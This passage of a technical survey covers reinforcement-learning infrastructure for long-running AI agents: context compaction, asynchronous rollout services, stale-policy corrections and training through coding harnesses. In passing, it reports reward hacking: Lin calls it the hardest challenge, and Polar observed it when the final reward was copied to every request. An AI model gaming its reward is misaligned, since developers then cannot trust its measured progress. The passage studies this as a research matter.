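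A result from METR suggests why the constant rate fails. GPT-5 had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between tasks, not from chance during an attempt.

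Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to produce OpenAI's pattern. Suppose agents succeed 80% of the time on half of the shorter tasks and 12% of the time on the other half, for an average of 46%. If the longer tasks are the same kinds of work at twice the length, the two success rates fall to 64% and 1.4%, and the average is 33%, close to the 35% that OpenAI reported. The success rates of OpenAI's agents do vary about this much, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to only 25% on those that involved writing inference and serving code.

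These data rule out a single failure rate for all tasks, but each kind of task could still have its own constant rate, in which case long tasks would be hard only because they contain more steps. Testing this requires versions of the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues had these for their addition task and found that the error rate rose with length, but METR's suite does not contain them.

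### Outlasting the context window

A model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a long enough rollout exceeds that limit. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, separates three properties that researchers often conflate. The horizon belongs to the task, the length of the context window belongs to the model, and memory belongs to the whole system. An agent with a short window can finish a very long task if its harness keeps the right information available.

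The most direct way to do this is compaction, in which the agent continues from its own summary once the context fills up. The agent can repeat this as often as necessary.

A summary has to leave things out before the agent knows what it will need. An agent debugging a program might record the bugs it has fixed but omit a fix that it tried and abandoned, and then waste an hour trying it again. METR's typical long task depends on this kind of information. The loss grows with each summary, so a detail with a 95% chance of being kept each time has only about a 60% chance of remaining after ten summaries.

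Chen and colleagues describe several methods that aim to lose less information when shortening an agent's context. Context-Folding removes the details of a subtask only once the agent has finished it. ACON reports that generic summaries drop details that later steps need, so it adapts the compression to long tasks. Git Context Controller lets an agent manage its context like a code repository, where it can save a state, branch off and merge the results.

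Using fewer tokens also postpones the problem. Chen and colleagues cite a controlled comparison on tool-calling tasks with structured data, in which agents either reasoned before every action or made a full plan and revised it only when necessary. Both approaches were equally accurate, but the planning agents used a third to a half as many tokens. The tasks were well defined, so the result may not hold where surprises are common.

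External memory keeps information outside the context and brings it back on demand. MemGPT moves material between the context and a larger store, much as an operating system manages a computer's working memory. Generative Agents, an earlier system, scored each stored entry by how recent, important and relevant it was and retrieved the highest-scoring ones. Unlike a summary, a store can preserve the original wording, but the agent has to find the right entry when it needs it. In one evaluation that Chen and colleagues discuss, agents became less reliable as the number of irrelevant sessions around the relevant one grew, long before the store was close to full.

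Losing earlier context can also help an agent. If its own errors make further errors more likely, a summary that omits them should weaken the effect, much as deleting earlier turns did in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. But a summary can also state a mistaken conclusion as fact and drop the evidence that might have exposed the mistake.

Developers can train a model to write better summaries without changing the learning rule. Because the model writes the summaries itself, the mask keeps their tokens and the final reward can reinforce them, although compaction splits the rollout into several training samples. The evidence that this works is mixed so far. Yin and colleagues found that SUPO, which trains the agent with summaries, beat plain GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus but did worse on live web search. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of having summaries from the benefit of training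 on them. A cleaner experiment would give two agents the same compaction and include the summary tokens in the update for only one.

Results like these also leave it unclear whether the model or the harness is responsible. Chen and colleagues observe that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they list the division between model and harness as a major open problem. If an agent loses track of a task after compaction, a developer might fix it with more RL, or with a few lines of code that copy the list of failed attempts into every new context.

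### Kimi K3 and longer rollouts

As RL compute increased, Kimi K3 took more steps and scored higher. This is the most encouraging evidence for developers who hope that more of the same training will let agents work usefully on longer tasks. If accumulating errors set a fixed limit on the length of useful work, the extra steps should have led to more failures instead of higher scores.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another large model, also shows that coding agents benefit from more RL spending. But some of that spending went into a more elaborate grader, so the reward changed as well as the amount of training. The grader separates good solutions and behavior from flawed ones in more detail than pass-or-fail tests can.

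An agent can take more steps without being able to handle longer tasks, since it may be checking its work more carefully on tasks of the same length or just wandering. The number of steps also depends on how the loss accounts for rollout length. The standard loss divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so two failed rollouts of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens count equally. Each token in the longer one therefore gets a tenth of the penalty, and training does little to discourage long failures. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trained agents to use websites from screenshots, compared this loss with one that divides by a constant. Time per training step stayed almost flat with the standard loss, while dividing by a constant led the agent to produce shorter rollouts as training went on and write fewer tokens at each step.

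Kimi K3's rising scores are therefore more informative than its rising step counts, but they do not show whether the model learned something specific to long tasks, such as recovering from mistakes or keeping track of what it had tried, or only became more reliable at each step. A developer could find out by testing checkpoints from several points in training on short and long versions of the same tasks. Given the gain on the short versions, the independent-error model predicts the gain on the long ones. Any improvement beyond that prediction would have to come from something other than more reliable single steps.

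## Running environments apart from the trainer

Slow rollouts leave hardware idle, so many developers run the rollouts and their environments as a separate service and let sampling and updating overlap. This saves expensive computing time, but some of the training data comes from weights the trainer has already replaced.

### The machines in a training run

Training an agent requires hardware for three jobs. Some graphics processors (GPUs) run the inference engine, which generates the model's turns, and others compute gradients and update the weights. The agent's commands run on ordinary processors (CPUs), inside isolated environments called sandboxes.

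*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that Amazon built to supply sandboxes for training its own agents. Most of the reported training runs used 16 GPUs, half for sampling and half for updates. In two weeks of October 2026, the service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 runs that trained coding agents, or about 26,000 per run. Requests came in bursts. One group of runs averaged 1.8 requests per second but reached 132 when two runs started together.

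Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs at list prices, so an idle GPU wastes far more money than an idle sandbox.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In a synchronous run, the inference engine loads the current weights and generates every rollout in a batch. A grader scores the rollouts, and the trainer updates the weights before the next batch begins. All the data is on-policy, apart from the numerical mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer, but one slow rollout delays the whole run.

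Suppose a system can run eight rollouts at once and trains on batches of eight. Seven rollouts take 4 minutes each, the eighth takes 30 because the agent keeps running a slow test suite, and an update takes 5 minutes. A synchronous system makes one update every 35 minutes, and for 26 of those minutes it is running only one rollout.

An asynchronous system starts a new rollout whenever a place becomes free, and the trainer updates as soon as eight finished rollouts are available. If one rollout in eight still takes 30 minutes, the average is 7.25 minutes, so eight places produce a batch every 7.25 minutes:

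| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | 35 minutes | 7.25 minutes |
| Rollout places in use | 21% | 100% |
| Time the training GPUs spend working | 14% | 69% |
| Updates made while the 30-minute rollout runs | 0 | about 4 |

The asynchronous system makes almost five times as many updates per day. Real gains are usually smaller, partly because a synchronous system can use the same GPUs for sampling and then for updating. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared its asynchronous system with this shared arrangement and measured a 1.76× speedup on a 4-billion-parameter model.

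The drawback is staleness, as the last row of the table shows. By the time the long rollout reaches the trainer, the weights that produced it are about four versions old. With GRPO, the short rollouts can become stale too. If all eight are attempts at the same task, the trainer cannot compute any advantage until the slowest one has a score, so the other seven wait 26 minutes. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag while the finished rollout waits.

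Adding hardware can make the lag worse. With 16 places instead of eight, the example system would produce a batch every 3.6 minutes, but the trainer would still take 5 minutes to train on each. Finished rollouts would pile up and become more stale as the run went on, unless the system discarded some or paused sampling.

### A rollout service from request to reward

Nvidia's ProRL Agent, released in March 2026, runs the agent's environment separately from the training program. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *ProRL Agent* that most frameworks manage the agent's whole rollout inside the training program. Starting sandboxes and waiting for commands mainly involves disks and networks, while updating a model needs GPUs, so the two kinds of work interfere with each other. A developer who switches to another training program may also have to rebuild the software that runs the agent.

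ProRL Agent moves the rollout to a server that the trainer contacts over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The trainer sends a task, such as a code repository with a description of a bug, and registers the addresses of the inference servers that hold the current weights. Each task then goes through three stages:

1. INIT starts a container with the task's files and gives the agent its tools.
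2. RUN alternates between the model and the sandbox until the agent finishes.
3. EVAL scores the result, which takes milliseconds for some math answers and several minutes for a large test suite.

Each stage has its own queue and workers. While one task waits for its tests to finish, others can start up or run, and a developer can add workers to the slowest stage.

The server returns the reward and the complete rollout, including the inference engine's log-probability for each token the model wrote. It sends the rollout as token IDs, not as text, which avoids the shifting token boundaries that Yang and colleagues found in T1. After an update, the trainer removes the old inference servers from the list and registers them again with the new weights. The trainer can also cancel rollouts it no longer needs, and the server then shuts down their sandboxes.

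In tests with eight GPUs and a 14-billion-parameter model, the full system completed 0.37 tasks per second and kept the GPUs 78% busy. When it had to wait for every leftover rollout instead of cancelling some, these figures fell to 0.30 and 65%. They fell further, to 0.25 and 42%, when the system gave every inference server the same number of tasks regardless of its workload.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained models on 293 software-repair tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 9.6% to 18.0% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 15.4% to 23.6%. SkyRL-Agent, which runs rollouts inside the training program, had reported 21.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Nobody has trained the same model with the same recipe under both designs, so the two-point difference could have many causes. The results show that agents can be trained with a separate rollout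 service, but not that the separation improves what they learn.

### Lin's argument about the environment

Junyang Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, makes a broader case for decoupling in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026). He first says that RL worked for the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because math and code offer reliable rewards that are easy to produce in large numbers. He acknowledges that this had already turned RL into a systems problem, since developers needed huge numbers of rollouts and fast ways to check them.

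Lin argues that agents have a different optimization target from reasoning models. A reasoning model has to reason well enough to reach a correct answer, while an agent has to keep making progress as it acts, which means deciding when to stop thinking, choosing tools, coping with incomplete observations and changing its plan after a failure. A model can only practice this in an environment that responds to its actions, so the policy trains inside a collection of browsers, terminals, search engines and memory systems. Lin says the environment becomes part of the training system in agentic RL, whereas in reasoning RL it is mostly a checker at the end of a rollout.

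He concludes from this that developers must separate training from inference more cleanly, or "rollout throughput collapses". His example is a coding agent that must run its code against live tests. The inference engine stalls until the tests finish, the trainer runs out of completed rollouts, and the GPUs do far less work than they would in reasoning RL. Slow tools and environments that keep state between steps make this worse. He warns that experiments become so slow that a lab struggles long before its models reach the abilities it wants.

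Lin also thinks that researchers should now care about environment quality as much as they used to care about the diversity of SFT data. He wants environments to be stable, realistic, varied and resistant to reward hacking. He considers reward hacking the hardest challenge in training agents. He expects the competitive advantage to move from better RL algorithms to better environments and harnesses.

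The essay contains no measurements, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report some in *PEARL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on software repair with 32 GPUs for rollouts and eight for updates, and rollouts still took 81.8% of the run time. Increasing the rollout GPUs from 16 to 24 shortened the rollout stage by only 10.3%, because extra GPUs hold extra copies of the model. Each copy then serves fewer rollouts but still has to read all its weights from memory to produce the next token.

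Adding GPUs also cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Zhu and colleagues estimate that with unlimited GPUs, the rollouts would still take 216 seconds and the update 164, so even if the two stages overlapped, the training GPUs would be idle about 24% of the time while waiting for rollouts.

They also found that having many turns makes inference less efficient. Whenever a tool replies, the inference engine has to process the new text before the model can continue, which interrupts the generation of other rollouts on the same GPU. In one interval with a 30-billion-parameter model, incoming text made up 97% of the tokens, and processing it took 26% of the time. Moving this processing to separate GPUs raised throughput by 9.7% with batches of 32 rollouts but lowered it by 6.1% with batches of 96, since the separation adds overhead.

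### Where the time goes

Lin's example suggests that the model mostly waits for the environment, but the largest published figures suggest the reverse. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on its model, describes agentic RL with contexts of up to a million tokens, in which rollouts and sandboxes persist when the system sets them aside. Citing the report, Lambert gives a count of 51,219,741 sandboxes, which sat idle for up to 98% of their lifetime waiting for the model. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter post about the report, gives the same count but says it includes evaluation as well as training.

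Amazon's sandboxes spent somewhat less of their time this way, between 74% and 91% in the rollouts that Yan and colleagues traced. So in both systems, the model spends most of a typical rollout generating text.

Moonshot reduces the waste by pausing sandboxes between commands. According to the newsletter post, saving a sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49, and a paused sandbox uses no CPU time or memory. Amazon keeps its sandboxes running with their resources reserved, though a sample of them used only about 10% of the CPU they had requested.

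The environment can still cause long delays when it grades the result. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 updates to find out what the trainer was waiting for. Getting a sandbox for a rollout accounted for at most 0.9% of the time per update. The final tests accounted for 8% to 11% with one test suite and 38% with two. Lin is therefore right that slow tests can keep a trainer waiting. But Amazon's system was already asynchronous, and in three of its four groups of runs the trainer still spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for data.

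Kimi K3 also shows that decoupling does not require separate GPUs for sampling and training. The newsletter post reports that Moonshot alternated the two on the same GPUs, which kept experiments with million-token contexts within a few hundred GPUs. Once a set fraction of the rollouts has finished, the system pauses the rest along with their sandboxes, updates the model and resumes them in the next round. Being able to set slow rollouts aside prevents the collapse in throughput, but it requires the environment to exist independently of the training loop, as Lin says.

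### Learning from old weights

When Kimi K3's system pauses and resumes a rollout, the rollout contains tokens from at least two versions of the policy. In other asynchronous systems, a whole rollout may come from a version several updates old. Engineers call this staleness and usually measure it as policy lag, the number of updates between the weights that generated the data and the weights being trained on it.

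Stale data differs from what the current policy would produce. Suppose the old policy ran the tests before finishing in 20% of rollouts, and the current one would do so in 40%. The old data contains half as many examples of testing as it should. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each example by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Examples of testing get a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and the others get 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This weight is the ratio ρ in GRPO's formula, and a rollout service has to return the probabilities it sampled with so that the trainer can compute it.

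An exact correction for a whole rollout multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. If 1,000 tokens have each become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and a single rollout can outweigh the rest of the batch. GRPO avoids this by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This keeps the weights moderate, but they don't correct for how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the rollout.

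Per-token ratios don't correct for changes in how often the agent reaches a given situation. Suppose the leap-year agent used to make the half-right edit in 60% of rollouts and now makes it in 20%. Stale data then contains three times as many attempts to repair that mistake as it should. If the agent still repairs it the same way, the tokens in the repair have a ratio of 1, so GRPO gives them full weight instead of a third.

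The advantage can also be out of date. If the old policy succeeded 55% of the time, a success in its data scores 0.45 above the average reward. If the current policy succeeds 80% of the time, the same success should score only 0.20 above the average. *COPC* (2026) calls this problem advantage staleness and corrects it separately from the weights on the samples.

Clipping limits some of the damage in successful rollouts. As lag grows, more tokens start out beyond the clipping limit and contribute nothing to the update. In failed rollouts, clipping does not restrain the update for a token that has become more likely, as the earlier example with a ratio of 20 showed. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that a fixed clipping range becomes more brittle as staleness grows, and narrows the range for the stalest tokens.

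A developer can also limit the lag by having the trainer reject any rollout more than k updates old, or by pausing sampling until the trainer catches up. In Relax, one setting covers the whole range from fully on-policy to fully asynchronous. For agents, the rollouts that exceed a strict limit are mostly the slowest ones, so discarding them removes the longest tasks from the training data.

### How much lag training tolerates

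A small lag often does little harm. In Relax's experiments, training reached the same reward in synchronous and asynchronous modes. But *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* varied the staleness limit k in training on math problems and found that admitting older data slowed early learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on larger lags. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on single responses, using GRPO with no correction for staleness beyond the usual ratio and clipping. The sampler received new weights every S updates. They varied S and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and found that the largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S.

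Lag is measured in updates, but the harm from stale data depends on how far the weights have moved. Ten small updates may change the policy less than one large one. Song and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how smoothly the gradients change, that the error from stale data is at most proportional to the lag S times the learning rate η. If the highest stable learning rate is 10⁻⁶ when S is 8, it should be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ when S is 32. Smaller updates usually mean slower learning, so lowering the learning rate loses some of the time that asynchronous training saves.

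A lower learning rate can also hide the problem by delaying the collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate of an unstable run may therefore only delay its collapse from 400 updates to 800. A reward that is still rising is weak evidence that the lag is safe, especially in a short test.

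With better corrections for stale data, training can tolerate considerably more lag. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO got worse on reasoning tasks at a lag of 16 and collapsed at 32. The paper's method, which controls how closely successive gradients align, remained stable at both. At a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 53.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Other methods for handling stale data scored four to five points lower.

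There is less evidence on agents. *COPC* tested asynchronous methods on math with tools and on search. In search, most of the existing methods collapsed late in training, while the paper's own method stayed stable and kept its advantage even at a lag of 64 updates. That method also trained 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

These experiments do not establish a single safe limit on lag, partly because they define lag differently. In one of Song and colleagues' possible settings, the sampler receives new weights every 32 updates, which gives an average lag of only 15.5. A limit of 32, by contrast, is the maximum lag of any data the trainer will accept. The tolerable lag also depends on the learning rate and on the correction. The lag of about four in the timing example is well below the values at which GRPO collapsed in *GAC*, but it could still be too much at a high learning rate.

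### Cost or learning problem?

A skeptic can reply that none of this is new to agents. Math solutions also vary in length, and developers already trained reasoning models asynchronously. Zhang, Ning and colleagues credit AReaL, a 2025 system built for language reasoning, with showing that controlled staleness can speed up training without hurting the result. Most of the evidence on how much lag is tolerable also comes from single responses, and the importance ratio is calculated the same way for a line of algebra as for a terminal command. A developer who distrusts stale data can return to synchronous training and accept idle hardware.

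This reply is right about the learning rule, so staleness is a poor argument that agents need a new kind of RL. It is less convincing about the choice developers face. Lambert notes that one rollout may make 2 tool calls and another 200. The wider that gap, the more expensive a synchronous system becomes, and a lab that cannot afford to wait has to make learning from stale data work, so the expense constrains how the model learns.

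Staleness may not be the only cause of the late collapses in search, since the earlier work on agent search found that agents trained with GRPO have collapsed for other reasons. The collapses therefore do not by themselves show that agents are also more sensitive to a given amount of lag. Comparing the same model at the same lag on single responses and on agent tasks would help to separate the effect of staleness from other causes.

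Running environments as a remote service also creates errors unrelated to old weights. Yan and colleagues checked 500 reference solutions to software tasks and found that 15 passed or failed depending on the test conditions. Blocking outbound network traffic accounted for 11 of these. They also found that the version of their software used in the 122 training runs, which dated from August, could report a failed command as successful, though their records do not show how often it did. An agent that received such a report would have chosen its next step as if the command had succeeded.

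In another experiment, they changed how the service supplied sandboxes for grading and checked tasks before training. Across six pairs of runs, models trained with the changes had a solve rate 2.33 percentage points lower on held-out tasks (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 4.22). The cause is unclear, because the changes also removed three training tasks and made half the gradings wait for a new sandbox. A stricter statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0625, so the difference could also be due to chance.

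Single-response training on code has the same grading problem because it also runs tests, but it does not have to preserve a working environment between turns. Pausing an agent is difficult for the same reason as replaying its steps for credit assignment. A system can save a sandbox, but a live website keeps changing while the agent waits.

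## Training through the software the agent is deployed in

Once rollouts run outside the training program, a developer can run them in the same harness that customers will use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, already builds prompts, runs tools and shortens long conversations, so a model that trains inside it practices under the conditions it will later work in. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this harnessed agentic RL and argues that it "differs fundamentally" from agentic RL in which the training program runs the loop, because the trainer no longer has the rollout as one continuous record.

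### Separate requests and responses

In the leap-year rollout, each new prompt consisted of the previous prompt, the model's output and the tool's reply, so the whole attempt formed one growing sequence of tokens. A deployed harness keeps a list of text messages, which it can shorten or replace, and builds a fresh prompt from the list for every call to the model, so a prompt does not have to continue the previous one.

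To train through such a harness, a developer redirects its model calls to a proxy, a program that forwards each request to the inference engine and records the exchange. The trainer then receives a list of pairs

(p₁, a₁), (p₂, a₂), …, (p_n, a_n)

where p_i is the prompt in tokens and a_i the response. Whatever the harness did between two calls is visible only through the next prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, describe a proxy from Nvidia that accepts requests in the formats of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a developer can train through a harness without access to its code.

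In the leap-year task, the harness might start a subagent, a second conversation with the same model, to look for other date functions in the repository. Later, it might summarize the main conversation to save space. The trainer would then receive three sequences from one attempt with one reward: the original conversation, the subagent's conversation, and one that begins with the summary, none of which continues another.

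If a harness resends a request after a lost connection, the record contains more than one response to the same prompt. Agent Lightning keeps only the last.

### When the same text returns as different tokens

A rollout can split into several training samples even without subagents or summaries. The trainer can join two calls into one sample if the second prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the first prompt and its response. Joining greatly reduces computation. If a rollout has 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, a joined sample has 50,000 tokens, while 50 separate samples total 1,275,000 because each repeats everything before it.

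The harness works with text, while the trainer works with tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, the model writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". The harness stores the word and sends it back in the next request, where the tokenizer splits it into "hav" and "ing". The tokens no longer match, so the trainer cannot safely join the calls.

He and colleagues found two other causes. The first is the chat template, which turns a list of messages into a single string and may format a message differently once others follow it. Qwen's template, for instance, can delete the marker that opened an earlier stretch of reasoning. The second is the software that parses tool calls, which may repair faulty syntax or change the spacing before it passes a response on, so that even the text differs.

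Yang et al. encountered the token problem in T1 and solved it by keeping the original tokens. He et al. object that this can create a new mismatch. If the model generated its next response after reading "hav" and "ing", but the trainer computes that response's probability after "h" and "aving", the data is slightly off-policy. The objection seems to apply to Polar, which puts the originally sampled tokens into its joined samples even though the model read the harness's version. It does not apply to a proxy that restores the original tokens before the model generates, because the model then reads the same tokens the trainer will use.

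Agent Lightning joins model calls into one training sample only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new sample. This keeps every response with the prompt that produced it, but repeats some computation. In its coding runs, on average, only 36% of rollouts stayed in one sample, and each rollout produced 2.4 samples. Those runs used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, so more elaborate harnesses may well split rollouts more often.

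Published recipes rarely include these details. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's account of how it trained an open model, lists two of them among the choices that made the training work: passing tokens instead of text between the programs, and using the same chat template from SFT through the agent stages.

### Counting by rollout or by sample

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. When rollouts are split into samples, that average can be taken over rollouts or over samples. He and colleagues give an example with two attempts at one task. The first succeeds, earns a reward of 1 and is split into three samples. The second fails, earns 0 and remains a single sample. Each sample inherits its rollout's reward.

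The baseline is (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2 when averaged over rollouts and (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3/4 when averaged over samples.

Counting by rollout therefore gives the successful attempt an advantage of +0.5 and the failed attempt −0.5, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Counting by sample gives them +0.25 and −0.75. If the tokenizer had split "having" the same way both times, the successful attempt might have stayed in one piece, and the two methods would have given the same advantages. He and colleagues prefer to count by rollout, because an accident of tokenization should not change how much credit a success receives. They report that Polar and verl Uni-Agent count by rollout, while slime and AReaL count by sample.

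The same question returns when the trainer averages the loss. He and colleagues illustrate it with a batch of three rollouts. Rollout A has two samples of 50 and 100 tokens, B has three samples of 30 tokens each, and C has one sample of 40. The table gives each rollout's share of the total weight under three ways of averaging:

| Method of averaging | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens in the batch | 54% | 32% | 14% |
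| Within each sample, then over samples | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Within each rollout, then over rollouts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The second method, which GRPO uses by default, gives B half the weight, although B has fewer tokens than A. If B had not been split, it would have received 25% of the weight for the same actions by the agent.

The other two methods ignore the splits, but they treat long rollouts differently from each other. The policy gradient sums terms for every token the model wrote, so longer rollouts have more influence, and averaging over all tokens preserves those proportions. He and colleagues found that this could destabilize training when a batch contained many long failures, so they weighted rollouts equally instead. But equal weights, like the standard loss in AsyncWebRL, do less to discourage long failures.

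They compared three combinations on software repair:

| Baseline | Averaging of the loss | Best validation score |
|---|---|---|
| By sample | Over all tokens | 35.0% |
| By rollout | Over all tokens | 33.1% |
| By rollout | Within each rollout, then over rollouts | 38.2% |

Correcting the baseline alone made the result slightly worse. This may be because the positive and negative advantages in a group cancel only if every rollout has the same weight. When long rollouts fail more often and also have more weight, the weighted advantages sum to a negative number. A baseline averaged over samples partly compensates, because long rollouts tend to produce more samples and so pull the average toward their own reward. The differences are modest, though. The gap between the first and third rows is about 13 of roughly 400 held-out tasks.

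Splitting rollouts into multiple samples also makes it harder to divide work among GPUs, because the number of samples isn't known until the rollouts finish. Ideally, the trainer keeps all the samples from one rollout in the same update. Otherwise, it trains on the later parts of the rollout after the earlier parts have already changed the weights.

With the third combination, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified after RL on about 6,000 tasks. On about 5,000 of these, the model before RL had both succeeded and failed in four attempts, so its attempts during training were likely to differ in reward, which GRPO needs in order to learn. The result shows that a small model can learn a lot through a proxy, but the experiment did not test whether this works better than running the agent's loop inside the trainer.

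Xu and colleagues compared treating every request as a separate sample with joining requests where possible. Over the same three training steps, separate samples required 1,185 updates and 189.5 minutes, while joining required 218 updates and 35.2 minutes. They also saw significant reward hacking when they copied the final reward to every separate request. They attribute this to noisy credit assignment, since each request received credit for the whole session without any correction for the number of requests.

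### One model in four harnesses

Polar's main experiment shows how much the harness can affect what there is to learn. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on 293 software-repair tasks, training a separate copy in each of four coding harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, Alibaba's Qwen Code and Pi. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness.

| Harness | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
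|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Before training, the same weights solved nine times as many problems in Qwen Code as in Codex, so the model could already repair software but rarely did so with Codex's tools. Training raised its Codex score from 3.8% to 26.4%, still below the untrained model's score in Qwen Code. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain to Codex's unfamiliar tool formats, handling of context and way of submitting a patch. Lambert also reads the result as RL teaching the model a harness it did not know. A developer who saw only the rise in the Codex score could easily mistake it for a large gain in programming ability.

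Familiarity does not explain all the results in the table. The model started at almost the same level in Pi and Qwen Code but gained ten times as much in Pi, so it may still have plenty to learn in a harness it can already use. The gain in Qwen Code was three of the benchmark's 500 problems, too few to distinguish from no gain.

Xu and colleagues tested each model only in its own harness, so their results do not show how much of the learning would carry over to another. Another project, Orchard, tested this with SFT instead of RL. It trained separate models on recordings from mini-SWE-agent and from OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, and tested each model in both harnesses. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of problems in the harness their training recordings came from and 19.0% to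 28.0% in the other.

### Training through several harnesses

Developers of large models now vary the harness during training. In its report on Kimi K3, quoted by Lambert, Moonshot warns that "training with a single fixed agent harness can cause a model to overfit". Moonshot's training environment reproduces five harnesses from configurable parts: Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on every kind of task in at least two harnesses.

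The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes such overfitting. A model can come to depend on the order in which its harness arranges the history, and do worse when the layout changes. It can also rely on cues from the harness for when to reflect and when to stop, and then fail to plan for itself in a harness without them.

*MiMo-V2.6* points out that the parts of commercial harnesses are tightly coupled, so a developer who uses several of them as a remedy cannot change one feature without affecting the rest. The MiMo team instead built its own small harnesses, which all start from the same minimal loop.

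Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea systematically. They divided a harness into five components (the system prompt, the tool interface, the form of the observations, the handling of context and the workflow) and wrote three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained on only 18, chosen so that any two versions of different components appear together in exactly two of them. Then they tested the models on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, which the models had never used. The table averages the success rates over three sets of office, research and coding tasks, for Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters:

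| GRPO training | 4B, new combinations | 4B, Claude Code | 30B, new combinations | 30B, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 24.5% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| One harness | 31.1% | 28.6% | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% | 44.4% | 41.2% |

Training through one harness helped in the others, so the models learned something about the tasks themselves, but training through 18 harnesses helped considerably more. The Claude Code columns are a better test than the new combinations, because those combinations contain only component versions that appeared in training. With PPO, training through varied harnesses also beat training through a single one at both model sizes, though by smaller margins for the 4B model.

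Le and colleagues reached a less encouraging result with a different design. They collected 5,543 rollouts on 183 software tasks through four harnesses (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful examples, then trained it with offline RL, which reused the recorded rollouts instead of generating new ones with the improving model.

Their main question was how to form GRPO's groups, a choice that arises only when training uses several harnesses. If every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B, separate groups for each harness produce no training signal. A pooled group gives the attempts in A an advantage of +1 and those in B −1, which provides a signal but may reward the model for having had better tools. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains through OpenClaw and Claude Code together, uses separate groups.

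Le and colleagues found little difference between using separate and pooled groups. Averaged over the four training harnesses, RL raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by 0.48 percentage points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled ones. After a correction for multiple comparisons, even the larger gain was compatible with zero. In a fifth harness that the model had not trained in, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. Success rates differed much more between harnesses than between the six versions of the model. Averaged over the versions, the rate ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, whereas the versions differed by at most 0.91 points when averaged over the harnesses. The mix of searching, editing and testing also changed far more with the harness than with RL.

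These figures are better evidence about one weak training setup than about the value of varied harnesses. The model solved only about one problem in ten even in its best harness, and every attempt failed on most of the 1,008 tasks that Le and colleagues tried for training, so there was little success to reinforce. All of the training, including SFT, raised the model's average only from 5.55% to 6.46%. Offline replay also prevented the model from trying out what it had learned. Collecting new rollouts once, halfway through, did not significantly improve the result in the unseen harness, but ordinary RL collects them continually. Unlike Bai and colleagues, Le and colleagues did not train a model through a single harness for comparison. Their study does establish that a comparison of two agents in different harnesses can easily reflect the harnesses more than the models.

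### Changing the harness during training

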